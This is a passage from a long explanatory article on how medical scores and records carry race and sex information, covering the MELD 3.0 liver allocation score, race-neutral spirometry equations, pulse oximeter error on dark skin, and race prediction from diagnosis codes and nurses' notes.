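Albumin is a protein that the liver makes. The new score also counts any creatinine above 3.0 as 3.0, so very high values matter less. In the developers' data, it correctly moved 15% of women and 4% of men into a different risk category.

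MELD 3.0 adds 1.33 points to every woman's score, although creatinine lowers some women's scores more than others. A woman with a creatinine of 1.5 and normal albumin loses about 2.6 points compared with a man whose kidneys are equally bad, and the correction restores about half of that. A woman with a creatinine of 0.7 loses nothing but still gets the 1.33 points. The Leipzig data show both errors. Rescoring the women as men, with a man's creatinine, raised their MELD 3.0 scores by a median of only 0.3 points, so the correction is about right on average. But the rescoring would have moved 41 women up to 20 or above and 23 women below 20.

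(Using sex also meant deciding whose sex counts as female. Plasencia (2025), in *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*, describes a new field, "Sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation". Hospitals enter "female" for anyone recorded as female at birth, and also, for example, for a transgender woman on feminising hormones.)

The Gender-Equity Model for Liver Allocation, or GEMA-Na, deals with creatinine more directly by replacing it with an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. The equation for that estimate was built for patients with cirrhosis and takes sex into account. The score therefore adjusts for sex where sex changes what a creatinine level means, and the size of the correction varies with the patient. The model's developers trained it on patients in the United Kingdom and tested it on patients in Australia.

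Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues compared GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 in Spain. Women on the waiting list had lower creatinine than men but worse kidney function by the GEMA-Na estimate. After adjustment for other factors, women were 57% more likely to die or become too sick for surgery within 90 days. Female sex still predicted these outcomes among patients with equal MELD or MELD-Na scores, but not significantly when the analysis used either new score. Among patients without tumours, GEMA-Na ranked risk better than MELD 3.0. Its concordance, a version of the AUC for outcomes over time, was 0.753 compared with 0.726.

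These results favour GEMA-Na, but only 74 women in the study died or became too sick for a transplant, and an effect can lose statistical significance in a group that small even if it still exists. Spain also has an unusually short wait for a liver, with a median of 55 days in 2022.

### Did MELD 3.0 help women?

The change helped women get transplants. Plasencia compared the year before it with the year after. For every 100 years that women spent on the list and eligible for offers, transplants rose from 78.7 to 112.0, compared with a rise from 92.4 to 108.9 for men.

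The evidence on deaths looks contradictory. Allison Kwong of Stanford, who helped develop MELD 3.0, reported in 2024 that fewer patients were dropping off the list within 90 days. The share had fallen from 14.4% to 9.1% for women and from 9.9% to 7.7% for men, according to Hep magazine. Di Napoli and colleagues concluded in 2026 that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the gap between women and men. Women's estimated chance of surviving 180 days on the list was 92.9% before the switch to MELD 3.0 and 92.3% after it, while men's went from 93.9% to 92.8%.

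Plasencia's counts partly explain this. Between the two years, the number of women who died or became too sick while waiting fell from 712 to 667, although more women were on the list. But women also got livers sooner, so their total waiting time fell even faster, and the rate of deaths and removals rose slightly, from 19.5 to 20.6 per 100 years of waiting. Di Napoli and colleagues also measured survival only while patients were on the list. Such an analysis counts a woman who gets a liver after three weeks as three weeks without a death, and leaves out any death her transplant may have prevented.

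So waiting was no safer for women, even though fewer of them died waiting. On Di Napoli and colleagues' own figures, the gap also shrank from about 0.95 percentage points to 0.51, mostly because men did worse, which weakens the claim that it persisted. They also describe both comparison periods as 443 days long, but the dates they give cover about 324 and 417 days.

The gain in transplants may not have lasted either. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, followed 60,159 American candidates until September 2024. Women's odds of a transplant relative to men's improved by an estimated 36% when the new score took effect, but the improvement had shrunk to 18% three months later and disappeared by the end of the study.

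### Priority for small bodies

Tanaka and colleagues also found that adjusting for height removed the difference between men's and women's transplant rates. A large liver may not fit a small patient, so small patients have fewer suitable donors. They also compete for small livers with larger patients, who can receive them too.

In the same study, women 166 cm or taller still had lower odds of a transplant than men in that height range. Some of this apparent effect of sex is probably due to height, because women above 166 cm average about 170 cm and men above it about 176 cm, based on the national survey's figures.

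Di Napoli and colleagues note that MELD 3.0's developers considered height but chose sex because its effect seemed larger and more consistent. Plasencia's report does include a body measurement, body surface area, which doctors estimate as the square root of (height in cm × weight in kg / 3,600).

| Candidates | Transplants per 100 active years, before MELD 3.0 | After |
|---|---|---|
| 150 cm or shorter | 68.4 | 88.5 |
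| 176 cm or taller | 99.5 | 117.6 |
| Smallest body surface area (under 1.66 m²) | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Largest body surface area (2.357 m² or more) | 112.9 | 142.2 |

The smallest patients received transplants at 61% of the largest patients' rate both before and after the change. In Germany, *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* found that shorter candidates of either sex were at a disadvantage before MELD, and that the disadvantage was larger under MELD.

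One proposal is to give extra points to the shortest candidates. Di Napoli and colleagues cite a simulation in which one or two points for the shortest 8% were enough to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Another proposal is to offer the smallest livers to the smallest candidates. Kling, Biggins and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Body Surface Area With Access to Deceased Donor Liver Transplant*, used a model to match donors and candidates by size. Women made up 84.0% and 61.6% of the two smallest groups of candidates (European Medical Journal, *Do Smaller Liver Transplant Candidates Wait Longer?*). In the model, those groups received 37% and 7.4% fewer livers, and the largest group received 6.8% fewer (Healio, 2023). Offering the smallest 10% of livers to the smallest 15% of candidates removed the disparity.

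The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American system, took up this idea. *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024* (McDermott and Balfour, 2024) describes a draft rule that would give points to adults in the bottom 15% for body surface area, but only when the donor was an adult in the bottom 10%. The committee preferred body surface area to height because it tracks the depth of the abdomen more closely, and that depth largely determines whether a liver fits.

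Such a rule would mostly help women without mentioning sex. It would also help small men, who face the same shortage of suitable livers but don't get the 1.33 points that MELD 3.0 adds for women. By Prince and Schwarcz's test, size would not be a proxy for sex here, because it also affects access to a liver among men.

Under a size rule, larger patients would lose some of the small livers they get now, and candidates just above the cut-off would get no help. Some short women would also be above the cut-off. A woman 155 cm tall who weighs 90 kg has a body surface area of 1.97 m², far above the smallest group, and in advanced liver disease much of a patient's weight can be fluid in the abdomen. Tall women wouldn't qualify either. They rarely have trouble finding a liver that fits, but their creatinine level can still understate their kidney disease, so the correction for sex would still be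 needed.

The draft rule has stalled. In July 2025 the OPTN (2025) committee reported that the federal agency overseeing the OPTN had ordered a pause in the wider redesign that included the rule. In January 2026 the OPTN (2026) executive committee moved into development a smaller project that would let small adults be considered for livers from lighter donors, but it did not approve any policy change.

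## How do body measurements and vital signs come to carry race?

Height separates men from women with an AUC of about 0.92, but it barely separates Black from white adults. In one American sample of healthy people over 40, the two groups' average heights were 167.1 and 166.7 cm. Other measurements do carry information about race, sometimes because people of the same height have different proportions, and sometimes because a device works differently on dark skin. Lung volume is the best-studied example of the first cause, and the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, is the best-studied example of the second.

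### Why a breathing test needs a predicted value

In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows out as hard as possible into a machine, which records the total volume of air (forced vital capacity, or FVC) and the volume that comes out in the first second (FEV1). An FVC of 3 litres could be excellent for a short woman of 75 and a sign of disease in a tall man of 25. Doctors therefore compare each result with a predicted value from a *reference equation*, which is based on tests of healthy people of the same age, sex and height. They report the result as a percentage of the predicted value or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it. By convention, a result is abnormal if it falls in the lowest 5% for healthy people. The comparison can affect whether a patient gets a diagnosis, a lung transplant, a disability payment or a job as a firefighter.

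For decades many reference equations also used race, because Black Americans have lower average lung volumes than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces the practice to Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor who reported a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lungs. In 1974 two researchers who had tested asbestos workers proposed a correction factor of 1.132 for Black workers, on the theory that differences in build explained the gap. In 1978 federal rules on cotton dust required employers to adjust for race so that they wouldn't turn away Black applicants with healthy lungs.

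Race-specific equations for lung function can help a healthy applicant get a job, but they can also hide a sick patient's disease. They predict lower lung function for Black patients, so if some of the racial difference comes from polluted air or dangerous work, they treat the damage as normal. The American Thoracic Society (2023) gave this as one of its reasons for abandoning race-specific equations. It now recommends a single equation for everyone, GLI-Global.

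### Trunks, legs and lung volume

If differences in build explain the difference in lung volume between racial groups, an equation could use measurements of build and leave race out. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, using a procedure they call ARC. They assembled a group of healthy people, chose variables that might plausibly affect lung volume, and measured how much of the difference each variable explained. They then built equations without race and compared them with equations that included it, on similar people and on people from another country.

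The study included 159,893 people aged 40 to 80 who had never smoked and had no lung disease or recent symptoms. Of these, 3,367 came from NHANES, the American health survey, and the rest from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants' forced vital capacity (FVC) was on average 871 mL lower than white participants' in UK Biobank and 687 mL lower in NHANES.

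Shah and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between races height explains by adding height to a regression that contained race, age and sex, and checking how far the race coefficient shrank. If adding height reduces an 871 mL difference to 723 mL, height explains 17% of it. They then added sitting height, which measures the head and trunk without the legs.

| Group, compared with white participants | Standing height, UK Biobank | Sitting height adds | Standing height, NHANES | Sitting height adds |
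|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 17% | 8% | 5% | 26% |
| Asian | 39% | 3–4% | 60% | 9% |
| Hispanic | no data | no data | 126% | 12% |
| Other | 43% | 3–4% | 61% | 5% |

The 126% means that Hispanic participants had smaller lungs than white participants only because they were shorter. At equal heights, their lungs were slightly larger.

Standing height explains little for Black participants because in NHANES they were, on average, only 0.4 cm taller than white participants. Their sitting height, however, was 2.3 cm lower. A person with longer legs and a shorter trunk plausibly has less room for the lungs.

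The 26% is less certain than the 8% because Shah and colleagues had to estimate sitting height for the NHANES participants surveyed in 2007–08. They used a model trained on UK Biobank that included race as an input, so some of the apparent effect of sitting height in NHANES may reflect race itself. In UK Biobank, where this problem doesn't arise, about three quarters of the Black–white difference remained after accounting for both heights.

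Body proportions also carry some information about race. By the bell-curve formula used for men's and women's heights, standing height separates Black from white participants in UK Biobank with an AUC of only 0.55, compared with 0.69 for sitting height. Using both should work better than using either alone, because the groups differ most in the ratio of sitting to standing height. If the two heights have a correlation of 0.85 within each group, the combined AUC would be about 0.78.

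Not all the evidence supports the explanation from build. Burney, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fibular length and vital capacity*, measured the lower legs of 5,500 adults at sites ranging from Iceland to Malawi. They found no clear relationship between FVC and lower-leg length relative to height. This weakens the theory without refuting it, because shin length is an imperfect guide to trunk length. They also point out that the theory is odd, because long legs are usually a sign of good childhood nutrition and one wouldn't expect them in a more deprived group. *The physiological basis and clinical significance of lung volume measurements* mentions other possible explanations, including the strength of the breathing muscles and the stiffness of the lungs.

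### An input that helped in Britain and failed in America

Shah and colleagues next trained equations on UK Biobank and added inputs one at a time. The table gives the average error in litres when these equations predicted the FVC of healthy people.

| Inputs, besides age and sex | Black, UK Biobank | Asian, UK Biobank | Black, NHANES | Asian, NHANES | Hispanic, NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
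| Standing height | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| + sitting height | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.44 | about 0.38 |
| + waist circumference | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 | about 0.38 |
| + immigration status | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Sitting height and waist circumference together cut the error for Black participants by 13% in UK Biobank and 24% in NHANES. Shah and colleagues present these figures as improvements on GLI-Global, but their baseline was a version of that equation refitted on 125,220 people from UK Biobank, about 95% of them white. The published equation was fitted to an international dataset. The results therefore show that measurements of build help, but not how much a hospital would gain by switching from GLI-Global. All the errors were measured in healthy people, so we don't yet know whether the new equations detect disease better.

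Build did not fully replace race. In UK Biobank, adding race to an equation that already included standing height, sitting height and waist circumference cut the error for Black participants by another 40%. In NHANES it cut the error by less than 1%, but some of the sitting heights there already depended on race.

Immigration status produced the largest improvement in UK Biobank, but it raised the error for Hispanic participants in NHANES by nearly half. Shah and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two cohorts, and their participation figures suggest that the relevant difference was how closely immigration status matched race. In UK Biobank, 70% of Black participants and 89% of Asian participants were immigrants, compared with 4% of white participants. Immigration status alone therefore separates Black from white participants there with an AUC of 0.83, the same as Liao and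 Voldman obtained from 108 hourly variables in Boston. In NHANES, where 15% of Black and 6% of white participants were immigrants, the AUC is about 0.55.

An equation trained on British data would predict smaller lungs for immigrants than for other people of the same height, because many of the immigrants in the data were Black or Asian. It would also lower its predictions for Hispanic participants in NHANES, 62% of whom were immigrants, even though their lungs were not small for their height. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

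Immigration status was probably a proxy for race in the British equation by Prince and Schwarcz's test, since most of its usefulness seems to have come from its link with race. There is a better reason to include sitting height, because it measures the part of the body that holds the lungs.

### What an equation without race assumes

The GLI-Global equation predicts lung function from only age, sex and height. Its developers fitted it to the same 74,187 healthy people as an earlier equation, GLI-2012, which gave separate predictions for four racial groups. According to *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025), 77.4% of those people had European ancestry and 4.8% were African American. The developers weighted each person in inverse proportion to the size of their group so that the four groups counted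 equally, which makes the equation a kind of average of the four populations.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi ask what such an average implies about why Black and white people's lung volumes differ. They treat a person's lung function as an ideal value minus a deficit caused by harmful exposures such as pollution or poverty. Some share of the difference between two groups, φ, then comes from one group's greater exposure. If φ is 0, the whole difference is normal and each group should have its own prediction. If φ is 1, the whole difference is damage and everyone should have the white prediction. For any equation that ignores race, one can calculate the φ at which its predictions would be right:

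φ = (GLI-Global − GLI-2012 for the patient's group) / (GLI-2012 for white patients − GLI-2012 for the patient's group)

Suppose GLI-2012 predicts an FEV1 of 3.50 litres for a white patient and 3.00 litres for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, and GLI-Global predicts 3.31 litres for both. GLI-Global in effect treats 0.31 litres of the 0.50-litre difference as damage and the other 0.19 litres as normal, so φ is 0.31 / 0.50, or 62%.

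Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimated φ from the records of 9,878 American adults. For each group, they moved the prediction from the group's own value towards the white value until the z-scores matched those from GLI-Global as closely as possible. The closest match was 62% of the way to the white value for Black adults, 39% for Asian adults and 13% for people of other races.

These percentages follow from the developers' choice of four groups and their decision to weight the groups equally, not from any study of pollution or poverty. Without the weights, GLI-Global would have been closer to the European prediction and would have treated more of the Black–white difference as damage. So leaving race out of the equation doesn't make it neutral about race, because the choice of groups and weights still determines how much of the difference is treated as harm, even if no one has to answer that question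 directly.

It is hard to say whether 62% is too high. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compare it with an earlier study led by Adibi, in which social conditions explained 26.3% of the difference between Black and white Americans and 6.6% of the difference between Asian and white Americans. But surveys mostly record adults' present circumstances, and lungs grow in childhood, so 26.3% could easily be too low. Separating harm from body build is also difficult in principle, because childhood nutrition affects leg length.

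The 62% is also an average over adults of all ages. Graham and colleagues found that GLI-Global predicts a higher FVC for women over 78, and for men over 91, than GLI-2012 predicts for any of its four groups. For Black patients of those ages, φ would exceed 1, as though more than the whole difference were damage. The developers had given each group the same weight at every age, but each group's share of the participants varied with age, and people of European ancestry were especially common among the oldest. The part of the equation that describes ageing therefore absorbed some of the effect of ancestry, which made age a weak proxy for ancestry in an equation designed to be independent of it.

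### Race-neutral equations and race-aware scores

Because GLI-2012 compares Black patients with other Black patients, its z-scores don't correlate with race. GLI-Global predicts the same lung volume for everyone of a given age, sex and height, so its z-scores are lower on average for Black patients. Z-scores used as inputs to a hospital model would therefore carry more information about race after a switch to GLI-Global. As *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, "race-neutral" describes how a doctor selects the equation, since nobody has to choose a race.

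The switch also changes diagnoses. GLI-Global classifies more Black patients and fewer white patients as abnormal than race-specific equations do, according to several studies cited in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*. Using the white equation for everyone would go further. *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* (Ekström and Mannino, 2022) estimates that it could classify almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function. Some of them would get treatment they don't need, and some would lose jobs or be denied surgery because they fall below a threshold.

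The main argument for using GLI-Global in clinics is that a given lung volume seems to carry the same health risks whatever the patient's race. In a 2012 study that Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite, Black and white patients with the same FVC had the same risk of death. Later studies found that race-specific scores were no better at predicting deaths, hospital admissions or breathlessness.

However, Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that prediction is a weak test of a reference equation. They invented an obviously bad equation, which predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, and used it to predict deaths within ten years among people with or at risk of lung disease. Its AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. It probably did better because it doesn't adjust for age. Older people have lower lung volumes and a higher risk of death, so the unadjusted score acts as a proxy for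 age.

Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) support GLI-Global, which Stanojevic helped to develop, but they accept in *Author Reply* that shared genetic and environmental factors may explain some of the differences between populations. They argue that because every reference equation has limits, doctors should reconsider decisions that depend on a fixed threshold.

### Oxygen readings and skin colour

Lung tests are specialised, but nearly every hospital patient has their vital signs taken. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska and colleagues investigated where the racial information in vital signs comes from. They used eICU, the database on which Liao and Voldman also tested their classifiers. From 10,763 stays, they matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients of similar age and the same sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. They also matched 392 Hispanic with 392 white patients, and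 222 Hispanic with 222 Black patients.

The classifiers used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first 24 hours. The best-tuned one separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.74, Hispanic from Black patients with 0.74, and Hispanic from white patients with 0.67. The researchers then varied the inputs for the Black and white patients, keeping heart rate and breathing rate in the tests of oxygen and blood pressure.

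| Inputs | AUC, Black or white |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Oxygen, by pulse oximeter | 0.72 |
| Oxygen, from arterial readings | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure, by arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure, from an arterial line | 0.63 |
| How often staff took each measurement | 0.57 |
| Arterial readings of oxygen and blood pressure only | 0.64 |

How staff measured blood pressure made almost no difference, but how they measured oxygen mattered a lot. A typical pulse-oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for white patients, while the arterial values were nearly equal, at 97.6% and 97.4%. How often staff took the measurements revealed little about race. Because vital signs are routine, doctors' habits may show up more clearly in the tests and treatments they have to order.

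A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs each differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation from the ratio of the two absorptions. Skin pigment also affects how much light gets through. A reading can therefore carry information about skin colour, and through it about race.

Most studies of pulse-oximeter error related to skin colour have used race as a stand-in for skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour directly, using an instrument that records the light reflected from the back of the hand. They tested 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and compared 11,018 pulse-oximeter readings with blood samples taken at the same time. Readings for patients with dark skin were on average 0.6 to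 1.5 percentage points higher than for patients with light skin, depending on the device.

An error of one point matters near the cut-offs that doctors use. When a patient's true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. Low readings for patients with enough oxygen were less common on dark skin. Martin and colleagues tested cheap fingertip devices that patients had used at home during the covid-19 pandemic, so the errors of hospital monitors could be smaller, but they do occur. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study in which 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients with readings of 92% to 96% had a true saturation below 88%.

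The same fault that lets a model infer race from oxygen readings also makes those readings less accurate for Black patients. This resembles the problem with creatinine in the liver score. A race-blind model treats a reading of 94% the same way in everyone, although the true oxygen level tends to be lower in patients with dark skin. Giving the model race would allow only a crude, partial correction, because skin colour varies widely within each racial group.

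The device can't fully explain the AUC of 0.74, because the AUC was still 0.64 with only arterial readings of oxygen and blood pressure. Age doesn't explain it either. Black patients in the matched sample were somewhat younger than white patients, but matching exactly on age raised the AUC to 0.78. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest that the severity score they used for matching may not measure illness equally well across groups, or that doctors may choose patients for arterial lines differently in each group.

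The smaller differences in these results are not very reliable. The comparison of Hispanic and Black patients involved 444 people, so each round of testing used only about 89. Among Black and white patients with particular illnesses, the best-tuned classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 for sepsis to 0.50 for heart failure. The low figure for heart failure could reflect something about the illness, or only the small number of patients who had it. Oddly, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.73 with pulse-oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, but only 0.61 with all the vital signs. The contrast between the two ways of measuring oxygen is more reliable, because it appeared with every method tested.

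Better oximeters would reduce both the error and the information about race in their readings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has proposed new recommendations for testing and labelling oximeters in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), that is not yet in force. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (October 2026) that the final version was only on the agency's second-tier list for the coming fiscal year, meaning the FDA will publish it if resources permit. Even after hospitals replace their oximeters, the records used to train models will contain years of readings from the old ones.

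## How do diagnoses, procedures and clinical notes stand in for race and sex?

Hospital staff take nearly every patient's blood pressure, but a diagnosis enters the record only if the patient has the condition and sees a doctor who looks for it and writes it down. Race and sex can affect each of these steps. A code can therefore reflect the patient's body, the care they received, or both. Diagnosis and procedure codes added little to names and addresses in the primary-care data described earlier, but most hospital models have codes and no names.

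### Codes that settle a patient's sex

A code for pregnancy, hysterectomy or removal of the prostate all but fixes a patient's recorded sex. The exceptions are coding mistakes and some transgender patients, such as a man who has given birth. But many patients have no such code, which limits what any one of them adds to a classifier. For a yes-or-no entry,

AUC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀) / 2

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two groups that have the entry. (Two patients with the same value tie, and the AUC counts a tie as half.) If 20% of the women in a database have a pregnancy code and none of the men do, the code gives an AUC of 0.60. Height gives 0.92, although height never settles the matter for anyone and the pregnancy code settles it for a fifth of the women.

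Sex-specific codes predict sex better in combination than individually. If 60% of women had at least one code that men never have, predicting sex from whether a patient has any such code would give an AUC of 0.80. With equal numbers of men and women, a patient with none of these codes would have a 71% chance of being a man.

No diagnosis identifies race as well as some diagnoses identify sex. Sickle cell disease comes closest, since it is much more common among Black Americans than white Americans, but only about one Black baby in 365 is born with it. The code is strong evidence of race for the few patients who have it, but its AUC for distinguishing Black from white patients is only about 0.501, where 0.5 is chance.

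### Diseases that are commoner in one group

Common diseases give weaker evidence about many more patients. Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied 61,782 visits to the emergency department of Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore for *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*. They counted how often each condition appeared on the *problem list*, the running list of a patient's illnesses that clinicians keep in the record. The percentages below describe the lists when patients arrived. The last column is the ratio of the two percentages.

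| Entry on the problem list | White patients' visits | Black patients' visits | Effect on the odds that the patient is Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 15.5% | 22.9% | × 1.5 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3.6% | 5.9% | × 1.6 |
| Heart failure | 3.2% | 4.8% | × 1.5 |
| Chronic ischaemic heart disease | 5.5% | 4.0% | × 0.7 |
| Transplanted organ or tissue | 2.3% | 1.2% | × 0.5 |

High blood pressure alone separates the two groups with an AUC of only 0.54. The Black patients were five years younger on average, so the difference in high blood pressure would probably be larger between people of the same age.

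Even when a disease is more common in one group, a patient gets the diagnosis code only if a doctor suspects it. Transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis is a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* found it about five times as common among Black patients as among others in one American health system. In a hospital where 10% of patients are Black, 36% of patients with a code that followed this ratio would be Black. But doctors miss this disease or diagnose it late more often in Black patients, so the true ratio could be higher than five.

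### Procedures that depend on what doctors offer

In the table, Black patients' visits listed kidney disease more often than white patients' visits did, but transplants about half as often. For every 100 visits with kidney disease listed, there were 64 transplant visits among white patients and 21 among Black patients. The two counts may involve different people, and some of the transplants were of other organs. Still, kidney disease without a transplant is better evidence of race than either entry alone, partly because of differences in who gets a transplant.

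The transplant code may also be linked to white patients partly because, as Teeple and colleagues suggest, they may be more likely to travel or transfer to Johns Hopkins from outside the area for specialist care. If so, the link reflects the hospital's referrals, and a model that learned it there could be wrong about patients elsewhere.

Treatment also differs by sex. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) found that men in emergency departments were more likely than women to be classified as urgent and to be admitted. Past admissions, a common input to hospital models, therefore carry a little information about sex. A record of a liver transplant would too, since, as discussed earlier, women on the American waiting list were less likely than men to get one.

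Models often use past treatment as a sign of how ill someone was, which works badly if doctors treated equally ill people differently. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that emergency doctors are about 30% less likely to prescribe painkillers for acute pain to Black patients than to white ones. A model that used painkiller prescriptions to measure pain would underestimate Black patients' pain relative to white patients'.

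### What a blank can mean

In a problem list, patients without kidney disease and patients whose kidney disease hasn't been diagnosed both get a zero. Statisticians call missing data *informative* when you can learn something about a patient from the fact that a value is missing, such as how ill they are or how easily they can see a doctor.

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 people with kidney disease, and that doctors have recorded 180 of the cases in the first group but only 120 in the second. Among patients without a recorded diagnosis, 20 of 820 in the first group have the disease (2.4%), compared with 80 of 880 in the second (9.1%). A model that can't tell the groups apart will give every patient without a recorded diagnosis a 5.9% chance of disease, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The diagnosis code is a very weak proxy for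 group membership, with an AUC of 0.53, but patients in the second group could still be harmed.

Teeple and colleagues looked for this problem in TriageGO, software that recommends how urgently to treat emergency patients. It predicts admission, emergency procedures, and death or intensive care from a patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint, mode of arrival and problem list, but doesn't use race. The researchers trained a version of it using the problem lists recorded on arrival. They then tested it twice on the same visits, once with the arrival lists and once with the lists from the end of the visit, when staff had filled in some of the gaps.

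On arrival, about 36% of problem lists were empty for both Black and white patients. By the end, 24.1% of Black patients' lists were still empty, compared with 20.3% of white patients'. The fuller lists raised the AUC for admission from 0.77 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.74 to 0.80 for white patients. These gains didn't differ significantly by race, and neither did the gains of 0.027 to 0.040 for the other outcomes. Some other measures did differ by race. For example, the share of patients whom the model wrongly flagged for admission rose by 5.2 percentage points among white patients and 2.8 among Black patients. Teeple and colleagues conclude that gaps in the problem list probably don't cause large racial disparities in this model.

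That conclusion covers only the gaps that the hospital later filled. Black patients were more likely to leave without seeing a clinician (15.1%, against 12.6%), and a patient who leaves gets no new diagnoses. The updated lists also partly reveal the outcome, because admitted patients have more tests and so receive more diagnoses. Leaving out new entries for sepsis and sudden kidney failure, which often begin during a stay, didn't change the results, but other diagnoses could have the same effect.

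In the model, nine of the ten most important conditions on the list were associated with a higher risk of each outcome, but high blood pressure was associated with a lower risk. Since high blood pressure doesn't itself prevent hospital stays, the most likely explanation is that people who have it on their list see a doctor regularly or come to the emergency department with minor problems. The entry is more common among Black patients, so it may lower their scores a little more often.

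Laboratory tests raise a similar problem. The study described earlier found that how often staff took vital signs revealed little about race, but a blood test requires a doctor to decide to order it. *Potential source of bias in AI models* discusses lactate, a test for patients with sepsis. Developers commonly replace a missing result with a normal value, assuming that doctors would have ordered the test if they had been worried. If doctors test one group less readily than another, filling in normal values makes the less-tested group look healthier. The same article cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 risk tools built on health records didn't account for missing data.

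Poverty can also lead to missing records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes a study of asthma prediction in which 41% of the poorest children and 24% of better-off children were missing relevant records. The model's error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest children as for the better-off children.

There doesn't seem to be a standard way to fill in missing values that reduces disparities between groups. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* simulated 10,000 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, removed values in patterns that doctors' decisions might produce, and compared methods of filling the gaps. It also tested the methods on real records. No method consistently reduced the disparities.

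### Nurses' notes with race taken out

Free text contains all of these kinds of evidence. Adam and colleagues tested how much of it remains after every mention of race is removed. They used nurses' notes on adults and newborns in intensive care who had identified as Black or white. The notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (668,768 notes on 28,032 patients, about 10% of them Black) and Columbia University Medical Center in New York (about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients, about 20% of them Black).

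To find the words to delete, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict race and read through the terms it relied on most. They removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from both sets of notes, and they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals from the New York notes. They then trained new classifiers on the remaining text. The best one combined two methods and used only the words in all of a patient's notes, ignoring their order.

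The model distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC was above 0.7 in every subgroup tested, including patients with diabetes and patients in each type of intensive care unit. An earlier study of Boston notes reached only 0.62, but it grouped all non-white patients together.

These are some of the words that the simpler of the two methods relied on most.

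| Kind of word | Evidence that a patient is Black | Evidence that a patient is white |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), pale, ruddy, rash |
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Family and religion | members, Baptist, Bible | husband, spouse, Russian, kosher, Hebrew |
| Care | ER | OSH |

"Mongolian" refers to Mongolian spots, bluish birthmarks that are common on newborns with darker skin. In the Boston notes, its weight was nearly seven times the next-largest weight in the same direction. "OSH" probably has its usual meaning, "outside hospital", which nurses would write for a patient who had transferred in. That would fit the guess about who travels to Johns Hopkins.

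Some of these words describe real differences in disease. The words for skin are more troubling, because Black patients have no medical reason to bruise less. Bruises and redness are harder to see on dark skin, so nurses may be missing them, though Adam and colleagues say their analysis can't establish this. Redness is an early sign of pressure sores, which are a risk for intensive care patients because they often can't move.

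Other words reflect how staff saw patients and their families. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. "Very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of white patients. At Columbia, "demanding" appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. "Difficult" is not always a criticism, since a "difficult stick" is someone whose veins are hard to find, and that phrase was also more common for Black patients. In one example, a language model classified a note as being about a Black patient, then changed its answer to white when the researchers added that the patient's mother was "loving and caring, independent with cares".

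Deleting more words helped only partly. Without the common words about skin, the AUC for the Boston notes fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Without the 25 words that most strongly predicted each race, it was 0.73. Removing those 50 words brought the centres of the two bell curves described earlier about a third closer together.

### Whether doctors can tell

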